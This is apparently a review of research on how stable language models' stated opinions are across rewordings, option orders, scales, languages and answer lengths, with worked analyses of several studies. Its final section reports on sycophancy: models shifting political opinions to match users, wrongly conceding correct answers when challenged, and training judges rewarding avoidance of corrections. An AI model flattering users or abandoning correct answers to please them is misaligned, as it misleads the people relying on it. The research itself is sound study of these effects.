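Röttger and colleagues then removed the options and asked the same two models to write something, such as a blog post or opinion piece, that took a clear stance on each proposition. A version of GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers on 99% of a sample from Mistral and all of a sample from GPT-3.5. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it chose from a list and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely, and neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition.

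This one-way pattern makes a political explanation less likely. Disagreement counts as left-wing on some propositions and right-wing on others, so a model with any politics could show the pattern if it tended to agree with listed statements or to argue against them in essays. The paper reports that most changes made the models look more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. If the models only moved from agreement to disagreement, this apparent political shift may simply reflect how the affected propositions were worded.

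Rewording the prompt also changed the models' free-text answers. Across ten writing tasks, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. These counts are lower than with listed options, although the researchers note that a tendency to disagree with the propositions would also make the answers look more stable.

### Reversed scales and rewritten cover letters

A year later, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested larger models, among the best of their time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point answer scale, and made two changes that didn't alter the meaning. In one, they reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important". In the other, they asked the model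 to reply with the words of an option instead of its number.

Both changes shifted the answers of all five models. Khan and colleagues converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and compared the average shift with the variation between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. The format effects were often larger than that, so a study that compares a model's answers with national averages could match the model to a different country after reversing the scale.

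However, the gap between countries is a low benchmark. Adjacent options on a four-point scale are 0.333 apart, so an average shift of 0.114 would result if about a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction. A shift can therefore exceed the gap between countries without any answer changing from agreement to disagreement. The exact sizes are also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula multiplies the average answer in each format by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. This would halve the difference when the two groups are equally large.

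Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that show up in a task. They took cover letters from applicants for technology jobs and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two contrasting tones, for example individualist and collectivist. The rewriting covered six cultural dimensions with 100 pairs of letters each. The models then rated the letters under varying conditions:

- **Comparison:** they rated two letters against each other or each letter separately. This had a significant effect on three of the six dimensions: indulgence versus restraint, where it was largest, masculinity versus femininity, and uncertainty avoidance.
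- **Scale:** they used four, five or six points, which had small but mostly significant effects.
- **Role:** the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- **Reasons:** the prompt did or did not ask for two or three sentences of reasoning. This produced the largest effect in the experiment, on long-term versus short-term orientation.

Some of these changes are less trivial than the paper suggests. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", a phrase missing from the other two roles, which could easily lead the model to favour a letter with a long-term outlook. The prompt that requests reasons instructs the model to give them before its rating, but the template below that instruction puts the rating first, so a model that followed the template would have chosen its rating before writing any reasons. The survey results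 are cleaner evidence of a format effect, because reversing a scale adds no information.

### Which changes matter most

Kamal and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt change in one experiment in July 2026. They tested four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature zero. Three sets of questions had correct answers, and three asked for opinions or values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. The table gives the average consistency ratio, which is the share of prompt variants that received the most common answer.

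| Prompt change | Objective questions | Subjective questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Averaged over all seven changes, consistency was 0.849 on objective questions and 0.787 on subjective ones. Changes to option order and layout account for about two thirds of that gap. Across both kinds of question, consistency was 0.913 under paraphrase and 0.407 under reordered options. Qwen was more consistent under reordering than the other model families, but its answers still changed more than under paraphrase.

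A model that chooses by position alone scores 0.5 if the order of the options is only reversed. If four options rotate through every position, it scores 0.25, while random picks average 0.53. Under the four-option design, a score of 0.328 on subjective questions is well below random guessing and close to the score for choosing by position alone. The paper doesn't report how many options or orders each question had, so the right comparison for its average is uncertain.

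The figure itself may also be wrong. After reordering the options, a researcher has to translate each chosen letter back into the option it stood for. Kamal and colleagues describe this step for substituted labels, but they do not say clearly that they did it for reordered survey answers. If they did not, a model that always chose the same content would appear inconsistent, and one that always chose "A" would appear perfectly consistent.

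Accuracy on the objective questions gives a rough check on Kamal and colleagues' results. The most frequent answer to a question is at least as frequent as the correct answer, so average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answers in a large general-knowledge test to each of four positions in turn. Llama-30B, a weak model by current standards, averaged 53% accuracy over the four positions, which implies a consistency ratio of at least 0.53. Kamal and colleagues report 0.485 for newer families, on a mix of questions that includes the same test. Their models may have been very small, or the answer letters may not have been matched back to the original options after reordering. Option order is probably a large source of instability, since other studies find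 the same, but the figure of 0.328 needs confirmation.

Every prompt also forced a choice, so the results do not cover free-text answers. The paper identifies the models only by family, without exact versions or sizes, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Its test statistics for each set of questions are identical to those for Gemma alone, which looks like a reporting error.

### Why a letter can attract an answer

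A model could favour an option because of its label, such as the letter A, or because of its place in the list. An ordinary question can't distinguish the two, because option A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated them in experiments on 20 models. To measure how much a model's accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across letters. It was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 on the general-knowledge test.

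Shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, barely changed the figure, which was 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the chosen option lowered it to 1.0. GPT-3.5's preference was therefore mostly for particular letters rather than positions in the list. Several other models still favoured certain positions after the letters were removed, with no regular pattern.

The cause of these preferences is less clear. Models of different sizes trained on the same data favoured different letters, so any imbalance in how often each letter is the right answer in the training text is probably not the full explanation. Zheng and colleagues suspect an interaction between the data, its order and the size of the model. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled did not reduce its bias, and asking it to reason step by step reduced it only a little. For survey questions,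 *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports a strongly positive effect of response order in one version of Llama 2 and negative effects in others.

Factual knowledge can outweigh a letter preference, while a weak opinion may not. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of an answer as proportional to the product of two parts, one for the letter and one for the content. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a question with the options "yes" and "no", the log-odds of "yes" are then

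d = c + b when "yes" is option A, and d = c − b when "yes" is option B

where c is the lean towards "yes" and b the lean towards the letter A. Suppose c is 0.4 and b is 1.0. The probability of "yes" is 80% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The letter changes the most likely answer whenever b is larger than c. If c were 4.0, the same letter preference would move "yes" only from 99.3% to 95.3%.

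### Averaging over orders

The usual remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the results. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but rotating them through four orders pairs every option with every letter once. Zheng and colleagues also propose a method that takes less compute. It estimates a model's letter preference from a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and removes that preference from its answers to the rest. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reverses the scale for half of the samples. The correction mattered because reversing the scale shifted the average answer of the paper's small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

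The estimated lean depends on whether log-odds, probabilities or final answers are averaged. In the example with a lean of 0.4 and a letter preference of 1.0, the log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6. Their average is 0.4, which recovers the lean and corresponds to 60% "yes". Averaging the probabilities gives 58%. At temperature zero the model outputs "yes" once and "no" once, so averaging its final answers gives 50%, which shows no lean.

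Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter. All the models substantially favoured or avoided the letter A. When the results were averaged over different orderings of the answers, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to an equal split than to the census results.

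Questions about sex or health insurance are odd to ask a model, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis on large opinion surveys. Models again looked most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. This gives a simple alternative explanation for some claims that a model reflects a particular group's opinions.

However, a model can have a lean even when its average is nearly uniform. If the letter preference in the example were 4.0 instead of 1.0, the two probabilities of "yes" would be 98.8% and 2.7%, which average to 50.7%, even though the lean would still be 0.4. The average also doesn't show whether a model is evenly split under every order or reverses its answer each time the order changes, so a study should report the spread across orders as well.

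### The first token and the written answer

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, like many others, read the model's choice from the probabilities of its first token, taking whichever answer letter ("A", "B", "C" and so on) is most likely. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write out an answer, but it can misrepresent a model that begins its answers with something other than a letter.

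Suppose a model's first token is "Sure" with a probability of 95%, "C" with 2% and "A" with 1%. The method compares only the option letters, so it reports C. But the model would almost always start with "Sure" and might then choose A. The letter probabilities describe only how it would answer in the rare cases where it starts with a letter, and its usual answer may be different.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' first-token probabilities with their written answers on 414 opinion questions. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, because a model that declines to answer still assigns some probability to every letter. Examples in the prompt also caused disagreement. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token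 method, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Written answers were also more stable in five of the six models when the options changed order. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy over ten orders was 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written ones. Part of that stability probably came from refusals, since this model refused about half the questions and a refusal is the same answer in any order. But *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a second study by an overlapping team, found a similar advantage on factual questions, where refusals should matter less. Reordering the options still changed the written answers more than typing errors or swapped words did, so reading the text removes one source of error but not the order effect.

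### When a paraphrase asks something else

A changed answer counts as inconsistency only if the question kept its meaning, and some of the changes in these studies may have altered it. In the Political Compass experiments, wording that used "perceive" produced a result at one end of the range for both models. Asking how someone perceives a proposition can mean asking how it comes across to them, which differs slightly from asking whether they agree. Some of the movement between the extreme positions may be a reasonable response to that difference. The objection is much weaker for "thoughts" and "view", which still produced opposite answers about sex outside marriage.

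The more rewordings a study uses, the more work it takes to check that they all mean the same thing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, expanded each survey question into 25 variants to train models on. Having people read every paraphrase, as Moore and colleagues did, would be slow at that scale.

The objection does not apply to every result. Reordering options or reversing a scale does not change the question, and those changes produced some of the largest effects. The part of the prompt that a study rewrites also matters. Röttger and colleagues kept the propositions fixed, and Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instruction. High consistency in such a test shows that a model's answers are stable across different instructions. It is weaker evidence that they would stay stable if the proposition itself were reworded.

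Some rewordings should change the answer in a known way. If a model says "yes" when asked whether an action was wrong, it should say "no" when asked whether the action was acceptable. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use such pairs to measure a preference for the word "yes":

bias = P("yes" to "wrong?") + P("yes" to "acceptable?") − 1

The bias is 0 for a consistent model, 1 for one that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". Translating the answers into verdicts and then averaging over both phrasings can cancel this bias, just as averaging over option orders cancels a preference for a letter.

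### Current models

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of autumn 2026 on opinion questions across the full range of rewordings, formats and option orders. The available evidence covers parts of that range. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer survey questions in the role of many different citizens. On seven questions, the simulated results differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 with the options shuffled. Shuffling made little difference to the average error, though individual answers could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

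Order effects still occur. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gave language models choices between two alternatives and fitted a statistical model with a constant term capturing any preference for one position regardless of content. With the alternatives swapped, that term was statistically significant for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper describes the bias as weaker than in smaller models, whose choices were too irregular for the statistical model to be fitted.

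Huang and Zhang came closest to testing consistency. They mainly studied how eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond when a user disagrees, but they first had to establish each model's usual answers. For each of 240 short moral stories, they asked each model 21 times for a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable", balancing the order of the options. In the three models that users' opinions swayed most, all 21 answers agreed on between 175 and 223 of the stories. Neither chance nor option order changed those verdicts, although 21 matching answers are still compatible with up to a 13% probability of the other verdict.

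That is far more stable than the models of early 2024 appeared to be, but the questions were also easier. The stories come from a collection about everyday morality, and human judges had largely agreed about them. A model that consistently judges an obvious wrong to be wrong may still give inconsistent answers about the death penalty or the level of taxes, where people are divided and the model's own lean may be small.

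## Related questions, other languages and longer answers

The models Huang and Zhang tested often gave the same verdict on the same story 21 times, but each verdict answered one question in one format. Someone forecasting a model's views would want to use one answer to predict others. For example, if a model answers that euthanasia is morally acceptable, they would want to know whether it will also answer that euthanasia should be legal, and whether it will take the same position in Japanese or in a page of arguments.

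### Several questions on one topic

In 2024, Moore and colleagues found that large models were about as consistent as people, or more so, across related questions. GPT-4 wrote the study's yes-or-no questions, on topics that it classed as controversial or uncontroversial in the United States, China, Germany or Japan. The set has about 760 distinct questions on 180 topics, or 8,005 questions on 335 topics counting every paraphrase and translation.

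The main results come from GPT-4o and from open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). The human comparison group was 165 American crowdworkers, of whom 84 answered several questions on one topic and 81 answered every paraphrase of a question.

The table gives divergence scores across related questions on controversial American topics. Lower scores mean more consistent answers, and a complete reversal scores about 0.46.

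| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A person who took one side of a topic in four answers and the other side in a fifth would score about 0.27, by the calculation that reproduces the paper's stated maximum. The average participant therefore changed sides about once in five answers. The models' lower scores are not fully comparable, because they are calculated from probabilities, while people could answer only "yes" or "no".

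Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. The split is rough because it relies on GPT-4's labels. Human annotators judged 77% of the "controversial" sets of questions to be controversial, but also 46% of the "uncontroversial" sets.

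### What a mixed set of answers means

Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Two of the five euthanasia questions ask whether legal euthanasia could be misused or lead down a slippery slope. The other three ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal and whether people have a right to decide how they die. Someone who favours legal euthanasia with strict safeguards might well answer "yes" to all five. If "yes" to the two warnings counts as opposition, that person would score about 0.44 without contradicting themselves.

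A model that says "yes" to everything would get the same score. It would score 0 on women's rights, where "yes" means support in all four questions. Scores on these two topics therefore cannot distinguish real inconsistency from a qualified opinion or a habit of saying "yes". The same habit could explain part of the difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics, because "yes" means support in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones.

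A tendency to answer "yes" can't explain all of the consistency. Sex education is among the four topics on which models and people were most consistent, yet answering "yes" to two of its four questions implies opposition to it. One of those asks whether teaching only abstinence is the best approach. A model that always said "yes" would therefore look highly inconsistent on sex education.

Logical coherence is a narrower test than agreement within a topic, because it concerns only answers that cannot reasonably go together. If a model says that all nuclear power stations should close, it should also say that the oldest one should. Over many conversations, a coherent model's answers would satisfy two rules:

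P("yes" to a claim) + P("yes" to its negation) = 1

P("yes" to A) ≤ P("yes" to B), if A implies B

The first rule assumes that the model always answers "yes" or "no". Huang and Zhang test this rule with paired questions that ask whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Most of the questions that Moore and colleagues grouped by topic are less strictly related.

A model's answers can satisfy the rules of probability and still contradict each other. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a claim 60% of the time and "yes" to its negation 40% of the time. These rates add up to 1, but if the answers are independent, the model answers "yes" to both in 24% of cases and "no" to both in another 24%. To detect this, a researcher has to ask both questions in the same conversation, where the first answer becomes part of the model's input and may make the second more consistent with it.

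### Steady or undecided

Surprisingly, base models in the 2024 study were more consistent than their post-trained versions. Across related questions, post-trained Llama 3 was about 60% more inconsistent than its base model. The base model was about equally consistent on every topic, whereas the post-trained model, like the human participants, was consistent on some topics and inconsistent on others. The pattern was less uniform for paraphrases. Most post-trained models were less consistent than their base models, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about Llama 3.

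A less surprising explanation is the scoring method. A model that gives "support" a probability of 67% on half of the questions about a topic and 33% on the other half would score about 0.12, the same as the Llama 3 base model's average, even though its most likely answer changes sides as often as possible. Divergence is low whenever all the probabilities stay near an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to even once option order was averaged out, so these models may score as consistent largely because they don't strongly favor either answer. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on one answer, and each change of side then counts almost in full toward the divergence score.

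Measuring both how strongly each model leaned and how much its lean varied would help to settle this. Moore and colleagues leave the cause open, noting that they had no access to the post-training data.

### Two verdicts in one year

Röttger and colleagues had published almost the opposite conclusion a few months earlier, after finding that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B reversed many of their answers when the prompt changed. Moore and colleagues suggest that model size may explain the difference. Mistral 7B is several times smaller than the models behind their main results, and most of the smaller models they tried favoured options in certain positions. However, they could not test how consistency changes with size, because they left out many small models that could not answer multiple-choice questions properly.

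The choice of measure probably matters too. Röttger and colleagues counted reversed answers, which gives too much weight to questions where a model is almost evenly split between answers. A divergence score changes little when the answer to such a question flips.

The prompts also differed. Röttger and colleagues reworded only the request and added a warning about a lost job, whereas Moore and colleagues used plain yes-or-no questions, reworded the questions themselves and randomised the order of the options. Moore and colleagues' average of 0.19 is about 40% of the maximum, and it counts as "relatively consistent" only because people did no better.

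Scoring both sets of answers with both measures would show how much the two papers really disagree about the models. Until then, their findings are compatible, because large models of 2024 may have been about as steady as people on average and still have reversed some answers after a trivial change.

### The same question in another language

To compare languages, Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate questions between English and the other three languages. They kept the country constant, so a question about American gun laws was still about American gun laws in Japanese. They describe models as relatively consistent across these translations. They had no human results for comparison because they had difficulty finding people who spoke several of the languages.

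The models also answered more consistently within some languages than within others. Every model was most consistent on American topics in English, including Yi, which a Chinese company developed. When the researchers used only American topics and varied the language, answers were still most consistent in English, though the advantage was smaller for GPT-4o than for the other models. Poor translations or less training text in the other languages could explain this result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

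Prompting a model in another language might also shift its answers towards the opinions of that language's speakers. Libovický tested this on four small open models, using World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. Native speakers corrected the translations. He compared the models' answers with those of respondents in six countries to see whether, for example, answers to German prompts matched those of German respondents particularly well.

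Libovický's results give little reason to expect a model prompted in Czech to answer as Czech people do. Matching the prompt language to the country was generally weakly correlated with his measures of agreement. The correlation was strongest for EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, where it reached 0.37. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, because he reads positive correlations as closer agreement, but his measures are distances, which should fall when agreement improves.

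### From a short answer to a long one

Most people don't ask a chatbot to choose between A and B, so it matters whether a model's multiple-choice answers predict what it will write at length. Moore and colleagues asked models for a paragraph of arguments about each question and used Llama 3 to classify which side the paragraph favoured. Classifications by two other models substantially matched Llama 3's. Most models were somewhat less consistent across related questions in free text than in multiple choice. Yi was 27% more consistent in multiple choice and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more so, while Llama 2 was 20% less consistent in multiple choice.

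A long answer can favour the same side as a short one for different reasons, so Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values behind each. They tested base and post-trained versions of five open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Most of the questions came from a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values that support each action. For example, if Emma is deciding whether to disclose her health status, honesty and courage support telling people, while privacy and independence support keeping quiet.

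In the short format, the model picked one action. Nair and Wang converted these choices into scores for 301 values using TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. They treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values, and the winning team's scores went up.

In the long format, the model had to write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. The score for a value v depended on how early it appeared:

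preference(v) = −average of [position of the first argument with v / number of arguments]

The two sets of scores were weakly correlated. Post-training modestly improved the match, but it remained poor for Mistral and OLMo. Among the long answers, preferences from 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled those from 5. Agreement was lower on broad social questions about subjects such as crime and technology than on everyday dilemmas.

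This does not necessarily mean that the models' values changed with length. Noise in either measurement would lower the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short × reliability of long)

Reliability here means the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. If it were 0.8 for the short answers and 0.5 for the long ones, the two sets of results would correlate at only 0.63 even if the underlying preferences were identical. The long answers were not perfectly reliable. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9, the ranking of values varied, and OLMo's varied so much that the model may have had no clear order of preference.

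The TrueSkill method adds up the scores of the values on each side, so it predicts that the longer list will win when the values have equal scores. In the paper's worked example, every value starts with a score of 25. Choosing an action with five values over one with two raises each winning value's score by only 0.013. Choosing an action with three values over one with four then raises each winning value's score by about 4.5. The scores therefore depend partly on how many labels each action has, which isn't evidence of what the model prefers.

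The two formats also differed in more than length. The prompt for choosing an action didn't say which values were at stake, while the prompt for writing arguments told the model to rank its reasons by its own values. A fairer test of length would compare a one-sentence recommendation with a long one on the same dilemma, classifying both in the same way. Still, the study is good evidence that, at least for small models, a ranking of values inferred from short choices cannot simply replace one taken from longer text.

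### From a few values to the rest

Claims that a model shares a country's culture often rest on a limited set of questions. Khan and colleagues tested whether a few cultural traits predict the others, using a 24-question survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. They split 65 countries among five models, 13 each, and prompted each model to answer from the perspective of each of its countries.

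An algorithm then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set of them. The researchers compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently the same pairs of countries end up together. An index of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full version hardly better than chance, but the index rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were included.

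The rise is partly a result of the method, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. The low starting point is more informative, but real survey data from the same countries showed the same pattern. In that data, a country's score on one dimension poorly predicted its scores on the others, so a model that imitated countries perfectly would also fail this test. Indulgence versus restraint contributed most to the human groupings, while uncertainty avoidance contributed most to the models'.

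Each country's answers also came from a single model, so two countries could be grouped together just because the same model answered for both. And since the models gave every answer in a role, the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own stated views on one subject predict its views on another. It does support Khan and colleagues' narrower warning that matching a country on one or two dimensions is weak evidence of matching it in general.

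Naming a value in the prompt did not reliably steer models' answers either. Moore and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to do things in her own original way, and asked the models whether they were like that person. An instruction to answer according to the relevant value, in this case self-direction, usually changed the answer less than one naming an unrelated value.

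### Matching averages with the wrong connections

Most comparisons between models and survey respondents take one question at a time. Libovický argues that they therefore miss the connections between answers. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

His self-correlation distance compares the table of correlations r between a model's answers with the same table for people:

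distance = √(sum over all pairs of [r(model) − r(human)]²)

The published figures must have been rescaled somehow. The tables for people are listed with a size of about 1.66, but the correlations of the 143 questions with themselves would alone give a table a size of about 12. The figures can still be compared with one another. The distance from people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1 across the four models and all the settings, while the distance between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

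The size of a table measures how strongly answers predict one another, whatever the pattern. Mistral's table measured 2.80 when the model reasoned before answering, and Qwen's measured 3.33 when the model gave only a number. Both are larger than the human table, so one answer from either model predicts the rest of the conversation better than one answer from a person would. Llama 3's table measured 1.70, almost exactly the human size, but its distance from American respondents was 1.29, which means its answers predicted one another about as strongly as people's do but in a different pattern.

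Models whose average answers were closer to the public's also tended to be further from the correlations between the public's answers, although the relationship was moderate (−0.39). A study that reports only averages could therefore rank a model higher even if its pattern of opinion is less realistic.

However, the strong correlations may come from how the questionnaire was given rather than from anything like an ideology. Each conversation contained the whole questionnaire, so earlier answers could influence later ones. If a run happened to begin with high numbers and the model kept choosing them, answers to unrelated questions would become correlated. Shuffling the questions for each conversation would show how much of the correlation comes from this.

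### How much newer models vary

The models in these studies are old or small. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) give more recent figures in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, but only for repeating the same question. They asked ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times, in English and with default settings. The questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality, and most had answer scales of 5 to 11 points.

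| Model | Questions with the same answer every time | Answers that differed from the most frequent one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.9% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 13.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium effort | 32.1% | 17.7% |
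| DeepSeek V3 | 28.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.1% | 25.5% |

Newer models did not always vary less. DeepSeek V4 varied more than V3, and Opus 4.7 slightly more than Opus 4.6. Raising Mistral Medium's reasoning effort made little difference. Wightman and colleagues present the results as qualifying the 2024 study's finding that models are relatively consistent, but that study read probabilities from a single run at temperature zero, so it could not have detected this kind of variation.

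Many of the differences may be small, since a change from 7 to 8 on an 11-point scale counts the same as a change from 0 to 10. A model can also be stable because it avoids taking a position. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint of the scale, and Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer in 20.8% of attempts.

Still, this variation limits how accurately anyone could predict a model's answers. Someone who knew DeepSeek V4's most frequent answer to every question would predict a single new answer correctly about 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for Opus 4.6. Someone predicting the exact answer from a related question, a translation or an essay could not expect to do better.

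## The user's views, assigned roles and long conversations

Most of the prompts described so far contain nothing about the person asking. In everyday use, a prompt often contains a good deal about the user, such as an opinion they mentioned, a stored profile the company added, or an hour of earlier conversation.

A model's answer may change because the model yields to the user, because the prompt assigns it a role, or because material has built up over a long conversation. These causes are easy to confuse. If a prompt describes the user as a committed conservative, a conservative answer could be flattery, or the model could have taken the description as its own role.

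### How human approval can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with post-training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined a common form of it, which has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called a preference model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score.
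3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

The choices show which answer people preferred but not why. If people are slightly more likely to choose an answer that agrees with them, agreement raises the score whether or not the answer is right.

To test whether people prefer answers that match their beliefs, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. A regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new pairs. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers.

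Six points sounds small, but training can enlarge it. Preference models usually turn a difference in scores into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that converts a model's token scores into "yes" or "no". A 56% preference then corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Many training methods raise the score while penalising departures from the starting model, with a weight β on the penalty. In the ideal solution,

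new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × exp(score difference / β)

If a model starts out agreeing with half its users and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11, and the model ends up agreeing with 92% of users. Real training rewards many features at once, and the reward for truthfulness favours disagreeing when the user is wrong. This may be why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model for Claude 2.

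The chatbots of 2023 were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

### A second look at the preference data

A preference for agreement may partly be a preference for correct answers, because users are sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), used a language model to separate the two. The model first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The last column of the table covers invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. It gives the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share that were less agreeable.

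| Human judgements | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public voters) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference for agreement was small on average and often strongest when the user was right. But excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in the first two collections. This is close to the 2023 figure of 56%, which came from part of the first collection, though that figure controls for other features. The two papers differ more in how they interpret people's choices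 than in what they found. The new study didn't train a model on these choices, so it can't show how much training would increase the preference.

Companies also use language models instead of people to judge answers, and the judge's instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with such a judge, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced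 it. The experiment shows that grading instructions can have this effect, but not that it is common.

### Political opinions from either side

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on questions with no right answer. They gave 13 models 450 short news items on subjects such as energy and welfare, each with facts that supported both the American left and the American right. The models gave an opinion in up to 200 words. In one condition, the user added a first-person statement that argued for one side. In another, the prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", but did not include an opinion from the user. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, then scored every answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

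The researchers measured a model's sensitivity as the gap between its average shift for right-leaning users and that for left-leaning users. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 10.3 points when users stated an opinion and 4.6 when the prompt only named their group. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had a gap of 15.8 points for the group label but moved against stated opinions, with a gap of −5.2. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made it look resistant to flattery. Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to group labels tended to be less sensitive to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76).

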